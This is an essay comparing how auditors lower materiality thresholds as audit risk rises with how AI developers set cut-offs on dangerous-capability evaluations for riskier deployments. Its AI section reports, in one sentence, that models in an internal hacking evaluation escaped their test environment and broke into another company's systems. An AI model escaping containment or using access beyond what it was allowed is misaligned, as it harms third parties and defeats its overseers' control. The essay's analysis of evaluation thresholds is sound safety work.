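# Setting stricter cut-offs on dangerous-capability evaluations as deployment risk rises: what the audit rule on materiality can and cannot teach

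## How auditors and AI evaluators use thresholds

In financial auditing, materiality is the size of error in a set of accounts that could change the decisions of people who use them. Auditors often learn to set it lower when audit risk, the risk of giving the wrong opinion on materially wrong accounts, is higher. Developers of advanced AI models test whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, for instance by making a biological weapon. They face a choice that looks similar to the auditors' when they set the score at which they will treat the model as dangerous. Some ways of releasing a model carry more risk than others, and whether developers can use the auditors' rule to decide how strict to be for each depends on how thresholds work in the two fields.

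### What an audit is for

A company's directors prepare its accounts, and investors and lenders rely on them without seeing the records behind them. In an audit, an independent auditor examines those records and gives an opinion on whether the accounts show the company's finances fairly, so that investors and lenders can have more confidence in them.

In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates auditors and sets the rules they follow. Its *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 200 (Revised June 2016)* (2022) requires auditors to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts as a whole are free from material misstatement. The FRC describes this as a high level of assurance in *The revised statement of auditor's responsibilities* (2025), but warns that an audit will not always detect a material misstatement. *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450 (Revised June 2016)*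 (2025), also from the FRC, defines a misstatement as a difference between what the accounts report and what the accounting rules require them to report, whether caused by error or fraud. For example, a clerk might enter the wrong amount for an invoice, or the directors might leave out a required disclosure.

Auditors test a sample of items and extend the result to the rest because, as the FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* notes, testing every item is rarely practical. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530 (Updated September 2025)* (2025) requires the auditor to gather evidence that the population (the full set of items) is complete, give every item in it a chance of selection, and project the errors in the sample onto the whole population.

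For example, a small company with a yearly profit of £10 million might be owed £8 million by its customers on several thousand unpaid invoices. The auditor checks a sample of invoices worth £1.6 million and finds that the company has overstated them by £40,000, or 2.5%. If the same rate holds for all the invoices, the company has overstated the £8 million by about £200,000. But the sample may be unrepresentative, so the auditor could miss a material error or conclude that there is one when there isn't. The FRC expects auditors to worry mainly about missing a material error, because that is more likely to lead to a wrong opinion.

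### Overall materiality and performance materiality

Whether £200,000 is a lot depends on two amounts that the auditor fixes while planning the audit.

Overall materiality is the size of error that matters to readers of the accounts. Under the FRC's *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016) (Updated September 2025)* (2025), a misstatement is material if, alone or together with others, it could reasonably influence the economic decisions that users make based on the accounts. Auditors commonly start from a percentage of a benchmark, and the standard gives 5% of profit before tax as an example for a profit-making manufacturer. But firms set different limits. The FRC's *Audit Quality Thematic Review* (2017) compared the internal guidance of eight audit firms and found that, for public-interest companies, some allowed up to 10% of profit and others no more than 5%. Among large listed companies whose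 auditors used a profit benchmark, 5% was the most common choice.

At 5%, overall materiality for the company with £10 million of profit is £500,000. This figure is a guide only to size, so an error well below it can still be material because of its nature. If readers care especially about one item, such as directors' pay, the auditor may also have to set a separate, lower amount for it.

An auditor who planned to catch only errors of £500,000 or more could miss smaller ones that together exceed that amount. Suppose the company has overstated its stock by £350,000 and left out £200,000 of costs. Neither error reaches £500,000, but together they inflate profit by £550,000. Auditors therefore plan their tests around a lower amount, performance materiality, which they choose so that small errors and undetected errors are unlikely to add up to a material one. Most firms in the 2017 review allowed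 between 50% and 75% of overall materiality, and two allowed as little as 40%. At 60%, performance materiality for this company is £300,000. Tests designed around £300,000 should find the stock error. Once the company corrects it, £200,000 of error remains, which is well below £500,000.

The standard for public-company audits in the United States, the PCAOB's *AS 2105* (2010), calls this working amount tolerable misstatement. (The PCAOB is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American audit regulator. British standards keep "tolerable misstatement" for the amount that an auditor applies to one particular sample, which may equal performance materiality or fall below it.)

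The projected error in the unpaid invoices, £200,000, is below the lower amount of £300,000, so the auditor can take some assurance from the sample. Had the sample contained £80,000 of errors, the projection would have been £400,000. That is still below overall materiality, but the auditor could no longer rely on the sample and would have to test more invoices or ask the company to investigate and correct its records. The auditor keeps a running total of all but clearly trivial misstatements and asks management to correct them. If management refuses and the remaining errors are material, the auditor qualifies the opinion or, if the errors affect the accounts as a whole, states that the accounts do not give a fair view.

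### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Unlike an ordinary test of skill, it is tied to a particular route to harm and a particular kind of person. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recommends asking what the model adds to the tools, money and expertise that a person or group already has. For example, a model that clearly explains a laboratory technique may help a novice a good deal but add nothing for a specialist.

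Results in biology depend heavily on what the test measures. In one study that CSIS describes, people without expert training tried to write a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus, and those with an advanced AI model had 4.7 times the odds of success of those with only the internet. A separate trial tested 153 participants in a real laboratory and found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed the stages of the work. A score on writing a plan is therefore only partial evidence of the ability to carry it out, so developers combine several kinds of test. The biology tests in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 ranged from virology questions to trials of how much the model helped people plan how to acquire a weapon.

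Tests of hacking ability can be more realistic, since a computer network is easier to imitate than a laboratory. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, was the first to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Other testers report the share of tasks that a model solves at each level of difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model solved 63% of the easy challenges in a set built on real software and hardware, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none at the top level.

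All of these scores depend on how the tester runs the model. At that success rate, a tester who gave Mythos Preview only one attempt at the simulated network would have recorded a failure seven times out of ten. Results also vary with the wording of instructions, the tools the model can use, the time it has and the skill of the person working with it. Testers try to bring out a model's full ability, a process called elicitation, by improving the instructions, connecting the model to suitable software or training it further on the task. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model scores in a test and what it could do with better prompting, tools or training. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found commitments to elicitation in seven of the twelve company safety policies it compared.

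### From a score to a decision

A capability threshold is the level of ability judged too dangerous to release without protection, and a test result has no consequences until someone has set one. Developers usually describe these thresholds in words. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, for example, is the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The next, CB-2, is the ability to replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new weapon of either kind.

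A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, but the harm that follows also depends on who uses the model and what protections surround it. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm itself. A risk threshold might, for example, cap the increase in the chance that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of economic damage. They argue that risk thresholds are better grounded in principle, but that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to base decisions on. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

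Testers cannot observe a model's real ability directly, only its scores on evaluations. Even with a well-chosen capability threshold, a developer therefore needs a cut-off, the score at which it will treat the model as having reached that threshold.

A developer might define its threshold as the ability to give a novice meaningful help with a known biological weapon, and test for that ability with 100 laboratory problems. It might treat any model that solves 60 or more as having reached the threshold. If it wrote harder problems, it would need a different cut-off for the same threshold. It could also keep the test and make the cut-off stricter by lowering it to 50. A model that solves 55 problems would then trigger the developer's precautions, which it would not have done before.

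Real decisions are seldom this mechanical. According to an outside review by MCNAIR, Anthropic drew on several automated tests and several that people ran by hand to assess Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. While still testing its Astra model, OpenAI announced that early results were too strong to rule out that level.

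When a developer concludes that a model has reached a threshold, or may have, it can withhold the model or add safeguards. Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. Others make the dangerous ability harder to misuse while people are using the model. For example, Anthropic uses programs called classifiers to detect hacking-related requests to Claude Fable 5, and passes those requests to a less capable model.

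### Ways of deploying a model

How much a safeguard can do depends on who holds the model. A model can do damage even if its developer keeps it for internal use, so that only the developer's staff and systems can run it. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the policy's Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it.

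More often the developer keeps the weights and gives customers access through its own servers. It can then screen users' requests, block accounts, or withdraw the model. It can also choose its customers. Anthropic, for example, gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to people and organisations it has vetted.

Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download. Users can then run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor use, and train it further, including to remove its safeguards. Once copies have spread, the developer cannot recall them.

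Deployment risk is the likelihood and severity of the harm that would result from a particular deployment if an evaluation had missed a dangerous ability. It can differ from one of these arrangements to another. The developer with the 100 laboratory problems might set its warning score at 60 for a model that it will offer only through its servers. If it plans to publish the weights, it has to decide whether to keep that score or lower it to 50. Auditors who follow the materiality rule look for smaller errors when risk is higher. Should evaluators likewise treat lower scores as a warning when a deployment is riskier?

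## What the inverse relation between materiality and audit risk says

The rule is usually stated as an inverse relation between materiality and audit risk: when one is high, the other is low. Accountants use it to make three different claims. The first is that an auditor who tries to catch smaller errors without doing more testing is more likely to miss one. The second is that auditors should plan for a lower performance materiality or more testing when a company's accounts are more likely to be wrong. The third, which goes furthest, is that overall materiality should fall as risk rises. On that view, an error of £400,000 might be too small to matter in a well-run company's accounts but large enough to matter in those of a badly run company of the same size.

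The claim about fixed work is arithmetic and is not a reason to lower a threshold. Current auditing standards support the advice on planning but give little support to the claim about overall materiality, which comes mostly from exam teaching.

### The older wording

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the standards that the FRC adapts for the UK. It issued its original standard on materiality, ISA 320, in 1994, and texts from countries that adopted it preserve the wording. Cambodia's version, *CSA 320* (2008), opens by describing its purpose as guidance on materiality "and its relationship with audit risk". A manual for auditors in Kenya, ICPAK's *Materiality*, gives the relation itself: "the higher the materiality level, the lower the audit risk and vice versa". (ICPAK is the Institute of Certified Public Accountants of Kenya.)

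In that sentence, materiality changes first and audit risk changes as a result. Suppose an auditor has planned to check enough invoices to find an error of £300,000, and then decides that errors of £150,000 matter too. Audit risk rises for two reasons, although nothing about the company has changed. An error half the size typically affects fewer invoices, so the same check is more likely to miss it. The accounts are also more likely to contain an error of at least £150,000 than one of at least £300,000.

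In this situation, ICPAK advises the auditor to keep the lower materiality and bring the risk back down by other means. The auditor can test the company's controls more thoroughly, which may show that errors are less likely than assumed. Or the auditor can strengthen the direct tests of the figures, for instance by checking more items.

The words "vice versa" made it easy to read the relation backwards. The *Proposed Auditing Standard* (2005) from Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB) puts risk first: "the higher the audit risk, the lower the materiality level". This describes the same relation, but as an instruction it is new, because the auditor now starts from a risky audit and arrives at a lower materiality. The board still told auditors to use the relation when deciding what tests to run. But it also told them to consider, when first setting materiality, how reliable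 management's information was, and that brings the chance of error into the overall amount.

### What the current standards require

The IAASB dropped the sentence when it rewrote ISA 320. The IAASB's project summary, *Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit and Evaluation of Misstatements Identified*, dates the first draft to December 2004 and the final standard to October 2008. Neither the FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 320 (October 2009)* (2009) nor the current UK version contains the sentence. Auditors must still consider materiality and audit risk together throughout the audit, but the standard no longer describes one as rising when the other falls.

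The current standard bases the two thresholds on different things. Overall materiality depends on the auditor's judgement of what readers of the accounts need to know. The FRC accounts for risk in performance materiality, in paragraph A13. That amount depends on the auditor's understanding of the company, which the auditor updates while assessing the risks, and on the errors that earlier audits found. If last year's audit turned up many small errors, the auditor will expect more this year and leave more room for them. For the company with overall materiality of £500,000, that might mean cutting performance materiality from £300,000 to £250,000. Overall materiality would stay at £500,000, because investors can tolerate the same amount of error as before.

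The order of the work is another reason to keep risk out of the overall amount. An auditor has to decide how large an error must be to count as material before estimating how likely such an error is. If the auditor then lowered overall materiality because the risk looked high, the risk would look higher still, since smaller errors are more common, and that would be a reason to lower materiality again. The auditor could simply choose to stop at some point, but readers' needs give a fixed starting point.

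Overall materiality can still be lower for a company in trouble. ICPAK advises auditors not to use the usual percentages when a business is close to breaking even, and to ask instead what level of profit or debt would cause its funders to withdraw. If a company is £50,000 away from breaching the terms of a loan, an error of that size could change the lender's decision. The same company may well be more likely to misstate its accounts. A comparison with healthier companies would then show low materiality and high risk together, even though the auditor considered only the lender when setting materiality.

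American auditing rules make much the same division. The PCAOB's standard, AS 2105, ties overall materiality to what would matter to a reasonable investor, a test taken from the US Supreme Court. When auditors set tolerable misstatement, they must consider the nature, cause and size of the errors from earlier audits. Unlike ISA 320, AS 2105 doesn't mention the auditor's wider understanding of the company in its guidance on tolerable misstatement.

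The two regulators differ a little more on when an auditor should change the overall amount partway through. The PCAOB asks for a change when new information makes errors of a different size likely to influence an investor. One of its examples is a large new contract that draws attention to one part of the business. The FRC asks for a change after any information that would have led the auditor to choose a different amount at the start, and it accepts a changed understanding of the company as a possible cause. An auditor who found the controls in disarray could use that wording to justify a lower overall materiality, though the wording doesn't require it.

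The IAASB's reason for removing the old sentence is unclear. Its *Basis for Conclusions* (2006), in which staff explained the main changes made after 48 comment letters, gives no reason. *Proposed Revisions to International Standard on Auditing No. 320* (2005), a letter of general support from the US Government Accountability Office, also gives none. The main findings of *Materiality benchmarks*, a study of letters from seven accounting firms, are about the definition of materiality and the use of percentage ranges.

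Grant Thornton (2005), a large firm, didn't discuss the sentence in its letter but did address the issue behind it. The 2004 draft had given the example of a company with very large, highly uncertain provisions (estimates of future costs) in its accounts. According to the draft, this uncertainty was no reason to set a higher overall materiality. Grant Thornton wanted the board to rule out a significantly higher or lower amount, because "estimation uncertainty affects risk, not materiality". If the board had come to share that view, it would have had good reason to drop a sentence that encouraged auditors to mix the two, but its staff never said so.

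Grant Thornton also proposed putting the advice on planning into numbers by having the auditor set tolerable error, the draft's name for the working amount, as a percentage of overall materiality and lower that percentage as the expected error rose. The IAASB declined to favour this or any other method. Its staff reported that the board knew of no "persuasive evidence to support one approach over the others", or to suggest that the choice directly affected audit quality. Auditors therefore have official support for using a lower working amount when they expect more errors, but no official rate for lowering it. The wording may change again, since IAASB (2026) plans to start another revision of ISA 320 in 2027.

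### What students learn

Accountancy exams cover the claim that the standards leave out. In late 2025 the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) set a question about a listed wind-turbine maker with revenue of $4,762 million. The examiners expected candidates to calculate a materiality range of 0.5% to 2% of revenue, or about $24 million to $95 million, then choose a figure from it in light of the audit's risks and justify their choice.

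Some candidates argued that materiality could go up because the risk was high, which disappointed the examiners. ACCA's *Advanced Audit and Assurance (AAA) September/December 2025 Examiner's report* (2025) calls the inverse relation "a basic principle" and treats it as a guide to the level an auditor should set. Yet something close to the older wording supports the candidates' answer. For a given amount of work, a higher materiality does reduce audit risk, because the auditor has undertaken to find only the larger errors. The examiners were right to reject the answer because raising materiality in this way makes the audit look safer without giving investors any more protection, but the older wording alone doesn't show this.

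ACCA also refuses a mark to candidates who justify their figure only by calling the audit high risk. It accepts more specific reasons, and one of them shows how far exam practice has moved from readers' needs. ACCA's *Advanced Audit and Assurance (AAA) March/June 2023 Examiner’s report* (2023) cites the company being a new client, which the audit firm didn't yet know well, as an example of a reasonable justification for a low figure. That is a good reason to test more, but it doesn't change how much error investors can tolerate.

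Other teachers explain the rule by its effect on testing. In *Materiality and its Practicalities*, an article by an examiner for CPA Ireland, McWall tells students to use the lower percentages when the assessed risk is high (for example, 5% of profit after tax instead of 10%) because a lower materiality leads to larger samples. Smith, in *What is a “High” & “low” materiality?* (2021), similarly tells ACCA students that if the accounts are more likely to be wrong, the auditor's tests must be less likely to miss an error.

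Both reasons support more testing, which an auditor can arrange by enlarging the samples or lowering performance materiality. Lowering overall materiality also makes the auditor stricter about errors that management has refused to correct, because the auditor judges those errors against the same amount at the end of the audit. Suppose two companies each earn £10 million after tax, and the auditor sets materiality at 10% of that profit for the safer one and 5% for the riskier one. An uncorrected error of £700,000 would fall below the £1 million limit at the safer company but above the £500,000 limit at the riskier one. The auditor could approve the safer company's accounts and qualify the opinion on the other's, although the two errors would mislead investors equally. By that stage the auditor has already found the error, so the risk of missing it is no reason to judge it more harshly.

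### The audit risk equation

How much more testing a riskier company needs depends on how the auditor combines the risks. The usual method is to multiply them:

AR = IR × CR × DR

AR is audit risk. IR is inherent risk, the chance that a material error arises. CR is control risk, the chance that the company's own checks fail to prevent or correct it. IR and CR together make up the risk of material misstatement. DR is detection risk, the chance that the auditor's tests miss the error.

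The auditor can assess inherent and control risk but can't change them during the audit, because they depend on the company. Detection risk is different, since it falls as the auditor does more work. The auditor therefore decides how much audit risk is acceptable, estimates the company's risks, and works out what detection risk they leave room for:

DR = AR ÷ (IR × CR)

Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%. The auditor sets inherent risk at 1, without relying on the nature of the business to reduce it, but judges that the company's controls would catch half of all material errors, so control risk is 0.5. Detection risk can then be 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 10%. If the controls are useless, control risk is 1 and detection risk must fall to 5%.

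### From detection risk to a sample

Auditors can use monetary-unit sampling to turn a detection risk into a number of items to check. They treat a balance of £10 million as ten million separate pounds, draw some at random and check the invoice that each drawn pound belongs to. Larger invoices contain more pounds, so they are more likely to be selected.

Suppose that tolerable misstatement for the balance is £300,000, the same as performance materiality. If the company has overstated the balance by exactly that much, and the whole error consists of invoices that should not be there, 3% of the pounds are false. One random draw has a 97% chance of missing them. The chance that *n* draws all miss is 0.97 multiplied by itself *n* times, which is close to e^(−0.03*n*). Setting that chance equal to the detection risk and solving for *n* gives the sample size:

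n = −ln(DR) × book value ÷ tolerable misstatement

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and book value is the amount the company has recorded for the balance. The formula applies when the auditor expects to find no errors in the sample.

With a detection risk of 10%, *n* is 2.30 × £10 million ÷ £300,000, or 77 items. With a detection risk of 5%, it is 100. The table adds two cases in which the auditor also halves the tolerable amount.

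| Control risk | Tolerable misstatement | Items checked | Detection risk | Audit risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | £300,000 | 77 | 10% | 5% |
| 1 | £300,000 | 100 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | £150,000 | 200 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | £150,000 | 100 | 22% | 22% |

The auditor follows the planning advice by raising the sample from 77 items to 100, which keeps audit risk at 5% even though the controls are worse. The auditor could also have reached 100 items by leaving detection risk at 10% and cutting the tolerable amount to about £230,000. ICPAK describes an adjustment of this sort, in which auditors who use statistical sampling alter the materiality level by a risk factor before they calculate the sample. A lower "materiality" in an auditor's working papers may therefore be only a way to get a larger sample, with no change in the size of error that matters to readers.

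An auditor who makes both adjustments may count the same risk twice. When control risk rises to 1 and the tolerable amount also drops to £150,000, the sample grows to 200. If weak controls are the only reason for both changes, the auditor has adjusted for them once through detection risk and again through the threshold. A sample of 200 would have about a 0.25% chance of missing an error of £300,000, the original tolerable amount. That is one-twentieth of the 5% the auditor was aiming for.

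The second adjustment makes sense if there is a separate reason for it. For example, the auditor may expect £150,000 of small errors elsewhere in the accounts that management is unlikely to correct. Those errors would count towards the total that readers can tolerate, so the auditor could accept less error in this balance. Grant Thornton's proposal is based on this reasoning.

In the last row of the table, the auditor halves the tolerable amount but still checks only 100 items. Half as many pounds are false, so the sample is much more likely to miss them all, and detection risk rises from 5% to 22%. As in the older sentence, lowering materiality without changing the work raises audit risk. An auditor who lowered the threshold to be careful but did no extra work would be less likely to meet the stricter standard.

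### Problems with multiplying the risks

Multiplying the three risks gives the wrong answer if the auditor assesses each one separately and the same weakness affects more than one of them. Suppose two kinds of company are equally common and the accounts of both contain a material error. At the orderly companies, the controls miss the error 10% of the time and so do the auditor's tests. At the disorganised ones, the controls miss it 90% of the time and the tests 50%, because incomplete paperwork hampers both. On average the controls miss 50% of errors and the tests miss 30%, which multiply to 15%. But the error gets past both checks 1% of the time at the orderly companies and 45% at the disorganised ones, an average of 23%.

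Defenders of the equation can reply that the auditor has put in the wrong number. Detection risk should be the chance of missing an error that has slipped past the controls. Most such errors are at the disorganised companies, so the correct figure is 46%, and half of that is 23%. With detection risk defined this way, the multiplication follows from the ordinary rules of probability even when the risks are linked. But auditors seldom have the records to estimate this kind of detection risk.

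Even a correct product may not be the figure investors want. In 100 audits with a 50% risk of material misstatement and a 10% detection risk, 50 sets of accounts are materially wrong, and the auditor misses the error in five. If the tests never raise a false alarm, the auditor approves those five along with the 50 sound ones. The equation gives an audit risk of 5%, because five of the 100 audits end in a wrong approval. But investors see only the 55 approved sets, and about 9% of those are materially wrong.

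The gap widens as companies get riskier. With a 90% risk of material misstatement, the equation allows a detection risk of 5.6%. Out of 100 such audits, the auditor again approves five wrong sets of accounts but only ten sound ones, so a third of the approved accounts are wrong. To bring that share down to 5%, the auditor would need a detection risk of about 0.6%. For the £10 million balance, that means checking about 170 items instead of just under 100.

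The usual defence is that the equation is a tool for planning the work, not for judging what the finished work has shown. When auditors set a risk at 1, they usually mean that they will rely on their own tests alone, without counting on a safe business or good controls. They rarely mean that the accounts are certain to be wrong, in which case every approval would be a mistake. Relying on tests alone is a sensible way to plan, but the 5% target then only sets the amount of work and no longer measures how often approved accounts are wrong.

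The inputs are also judgements. Nobody has counted how often this company's controls fail, so an auditor who enters 0.5 could as easily have entered 0.7. ISA 320 describes audit risk only as "a function of" the risk of material misstatement and detection risk, so it doesn't commit auditors to a particular formula. In the sampling formula, misjudging control risk changes the sample size fairly little, because the sample grows with the logarithm of the risk. If control risk is really 0.7, the auditor needs 88 items instead of 77, and checking only 77 raises audit risk from 5% to 7%. Changing the threshold has a much larger effect. Halving the tolerable amount always doubles the sample, while doubling control risk adds only 23 items in this example.

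## Whether auditors lower materiality when risk is higher

Lowering a threshold means more testing, which takes time, yet auditing standards let auditors decide how far to lower it. Regulators can read auditors' working papers, and UK regulators have twice examined how auditors use this discretion.

### What the FRC found in audit files

In 2013 the FRC examined 26 audits at the six largest UK firms. In most cases the auditors had set materiality at the maximum their firm allowed, whatever risks they had identified. This was especially common for performance materiality, the amount that auditors are supposed to lower when they expect more errors. At three firms, auditors used the highest percentage permitted in every audit reviewed, and at a fourth they did so in more than half. They generally did not record a reason for the choice in their files.

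Moving down from the maximum adds a lot of audit work. If a company's overall materiality is £500,000, lowering performance materiality from 75% to 50% of that figure cuts it from £375,000 to £250,000. At a detection risk of 10%, the auditor's sample from a £10 million balance grows from 62 items to 93.

Some decisions went directly against the rule. One team set overall materiality above its firm's maximum for a company in the firm's highest risk category. It was doubtful that the company could stay in business, and the team had found many errors there in the past, but the file contained no evidence that anyone had considered these risks. Another team raised performance materiality from 50% to 75% of the overall amount, partly to offset a fall in that amount.

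Auditors who stayed below their firm's maximum weren't necessarily stricter, because the firm's limit mattered more than the individual auditor's restraint. At two firms, auditors always used the highest percentage allowed for overall materiality, and at three others they never did. But the firms whose auditors stayed below the maximum tended to allow wider ranges, and their auditors generally set higher materiality. At one of them, most audits used a higher percentage than either of the first two firms permitted.

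Audit fees were under pressure, and in the previous two years five of the six firms had also changed their guidance in ways that could raise materiality or reduce testing. One doubled its default percentages for revenue and total assets and told auditors to start from the top of the range. Another more than tripled one of its maximums, in an initiative that the FRC thought was mainly about efficiency.

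Twenty-six audits are too few to show how common these habits were across the profession. The FRC also deliberately included at least one company from each audit firm's clients that was making a loss or close to it. But if auditors had been following the rule, that choice should have turned up more low thresholds.

Practice had improved by the time of the FRC's 2017 review, which covered 32 audits at eight firms. The FRC was satisfied that most firms had acted on its main criticisms, including the failure to consider risk when setting performance materiality. Four of the original six firms had lowered their limits for materiality based on profit, although one of the other two had raised the top of its range. The most aggressive firm in 2013 had become the most cautious, using less than 5% of profit in about half of its audits of large listed companies where profit was the benchmark.

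The FRC's criticism probably helped. A new rule that made auditors publish their materiality may also have helped, because it let investors and audit committees (the directors who oversee a company's audit) compare firms. At three firms, auditors who chose the upper end of a range still didn't justify it adequately.

### Size, hours and restatements

The largest body of evidence comes from American inspection records. *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments* (Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, 2019) analysed the overall materiality that the eight largest audit firms reported to the PCAOB for 4,284 annual audits of 2,150 companies, which the PCAOB inspected between 2005 and 2015. Differences in the companies' profit, revenue and assets explained about 90% of the variation in dollar materiality.

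That is weaker evidence against an effect of risk than it seems, because materiality varies so much with company size. It might be £50 million at a very large company and £500,000 at a small one. Cutting the small company's figure by a third because its records are poor would make little difference next to that gap, so auditors could respond strongly to risk and still produce a figure near 90%. They also weighted profit, revenue and assets differently depending on circumstances such as the company's financial performance, so the 90% may include some of their response to risk.

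To compare companies of different sizes, the researchers worked out a normal range of materiality for each one and located the auditor's figure within it. If a company's range ran from £300,000 to £700,000, a figure of £650,000 would count as loose. Auditors who set looser materiality tended to work fewer hours, charge lower fees and propose smaller corrections. In extreme cases, looser materiality was also associated with more restatements, which are corrections to accounts a company has already published.

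The extra restatements suggest that auditors missed errors in the loosest audits. Auditors might also propose smaller corrections if they loosened materiality only where there was little to correct, as the rule recommends, but companies with few errors should have few restatements. A weak audit team could still be the underlying cause, if it sets materiality loosely and also overlooks errors for other reasons. The sample may not be typical either, because the PCAOB picks audits that it suspects are deficient. Choudhary and colleagues tested for this and were largely reassured, though they couldn't rule it out.

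British data show a similar link with effort. Dwyer, Brennan and Kirwan (2022) studied 328 of the 350 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange in *Audit Materiality and Audit Effort*, and found that auditors who set materiality higher relative to the company's assets charged lower fees. Fees are a less direct measure of work than hours, because auditors also charge more for risky clients. The same pattern would appear if auditors lowered materiality and raised fees for those clients without doing any extra work.

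Auditors can also loosen materiality by keeping the percentage the same and changing the profit figure they apply it to. Dwyer and colleagues cite Hallman and co-authors (2022), who found that 61% of UK audits used an adjusted benchmark, such as profit before restructuring costs, and that the adjustment raised materiality 88% of the time. Dwyer and colleagues also describe the 1997 audit of Enron, an energy company that later collapsed. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, used a "normalised" income figure that gave materiality of $55 million, and Enron left $51 million of errors uncorrected. At 5% to 10% of the $105 million net income Enron reported, materiality would have been between about $5 million and $10 million, far below the uncorrected errors.

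Adjusted benchmarks don't always mean less audit work. In Dwyer and colleagues' data, companies with adjusted benchmarks paid higher fees, perhaps because the unusual events that led to the adjustments also needed auditing.

### Whether riskier clients get lower thresholds

Some auditors set lower materiality for riskier clients. Blokdijk and colleagues (2003) studied Dutch audits from 1998 and 1999. Allowing for company size, they found that auditors set lower planning materiality, the amount chosen at the start of an audit, for companies with weaker controls, more complex businesses or lower returns on assets. Auditors also chose lower amounts where managers might have manipulated the accounts to show a small profit or a small loss.

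The finding on controls is the clearest sign that auditors respond to risk, because weak controls make errors more likely without changing how much error readers can tolerate. The findings on low returns and near-zero earnings are harder to interpret, since readers also tolerate less error in a company near break-even. The audits were also done while the international standard still included the inverse relation between materiality and risk, which may have encouraged auditors to consider risk when setting overall materiality.

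Research on UK companies is similarly hard to interpret. *Mandatorily Disclosed Materiality Thresholds, their Determinants, and their Association with Earnings Multiples* reports lower materiality at companies that relied more on debt and at those where insiders held more of the shares. Heavily indebted companies may well be riskier to audit, but auditors could also have set lower materiality for them solely because of lenders' needs. The paper itself uses debt as a proxy for readers' demand for reliable information. A thesis, *The role of the extended audit report and materiality*, offers similar but weaker evidence. It covered 68 large UK companies over six years and found that features of the audit, the company and its governance all affected materiality.

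The best comparison for performance materiality comes from the Committee of European Auditing Oversight Bodies (CEAOB, 2022), which collected data on 495 audits of banks, insurers and other public-interest companies in 21 countries, all by the four largest audit firms. The table gives average performance materiality as a percentage of overall materiality.

| Firm | Percentages in the firm's guidance | Existing clients | First-year audits | Lower for riskier engagements? |
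|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% or 75% | 63% | 51% | Yes |
| B | 50%, 75% or 90% | 77% | 68% | Hardly |
| C | None set | 76% | 75% | Yes |
| D | 50%, 65% or 75% | 72% | 70% | Hardly |

Firm A's auditors treated first-year audits as riskier. If they used only the two percentages in their guidance, they must have chosen 50% in about 95% of first-year audits and in just under half of the others. Firm C's auditors hardly distinguished between new and existing clients. For a new client with overall materiality of £500,000, performance materiality would have averaged about £256,000 at Firm A and £373,000 at Firm C.

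The last column uses a different measure, engagement risk, which the auditors rated themselves. It includes business risks to the client and to the audit firm as well as the risk of a wrong opinion. An auditor might rate a client as high-risk because a scandal there would damage the audit firm's reputation, even if the accounts were likely to be right. The auditor would then have no reason to lower performance materiality. The firms may also have used the scale differently. Firm A rated 6% of its engagements as high-risk, while the other three each rated between 21% and 23%. CEAOB warns that its sample was not statistical, so the averages may not hold for other audits by the same firms.

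Auditors can respond to higher risk by lowering materiality or by adding tests, so an unchanged threshold doesn't prove that the auditor ignored the risk. Two audit reports on British companies for 2021 show both approaches. In NCC Group's *Annual Report 2021*, the auditor says it set performance materiality at 65% of overall materiality because of misstatements and weak controls in the previous period. In S4Capital's *Annual Report and Accounts 2021*, the auditor had chosen a figure at the upper end of its normal range before problems emerged in how part of the group recorded revenue. It kept that figure and carried out extra procedures on the six parts of the business with deficient controls. A study that looked only at thresholds would miss this response.

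NCC Group's report also shows that performance materiality can change even when the percentage used to set it does not. The auditor had also used 65% the year before, but overall materiality had since risen, so performance materiality rose from £0.5 million to £0.78 million.

Bernardi and Pincus (1996), in *The Relationship Between Materiality Thresholds and Judgments of Fraud Risk*, gave 152 managers from the six largest audit firms a simulated audit based on a real one in which the auditors had missed a material fraud. The managers set materiality, judged the risk of fraud and chose which evidence to examine. Their materiality figures varied, but the differences had no statistically significant relation to how high they judged the risk of fraud or to how much evidence they examined.

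All the managers saw the same company, so the experiment tested whether those who considered it riskier also set a lower threshold. Blokdijk and colleagues compared different companies. Both results can be right if some auditors are stricter than others with every client, and each auditor is a little stricter when a client's controls are weak. A Dutch study of auditors' personal characteristics, *Welke impact hebben persoonskenmerken van de accountant op de uitvoeringsmaterialiteit*, supports the first part of this explanation. It found that experience as a partner and industry specialisation led to lower performance materiality, while general experience made no apparent difference.

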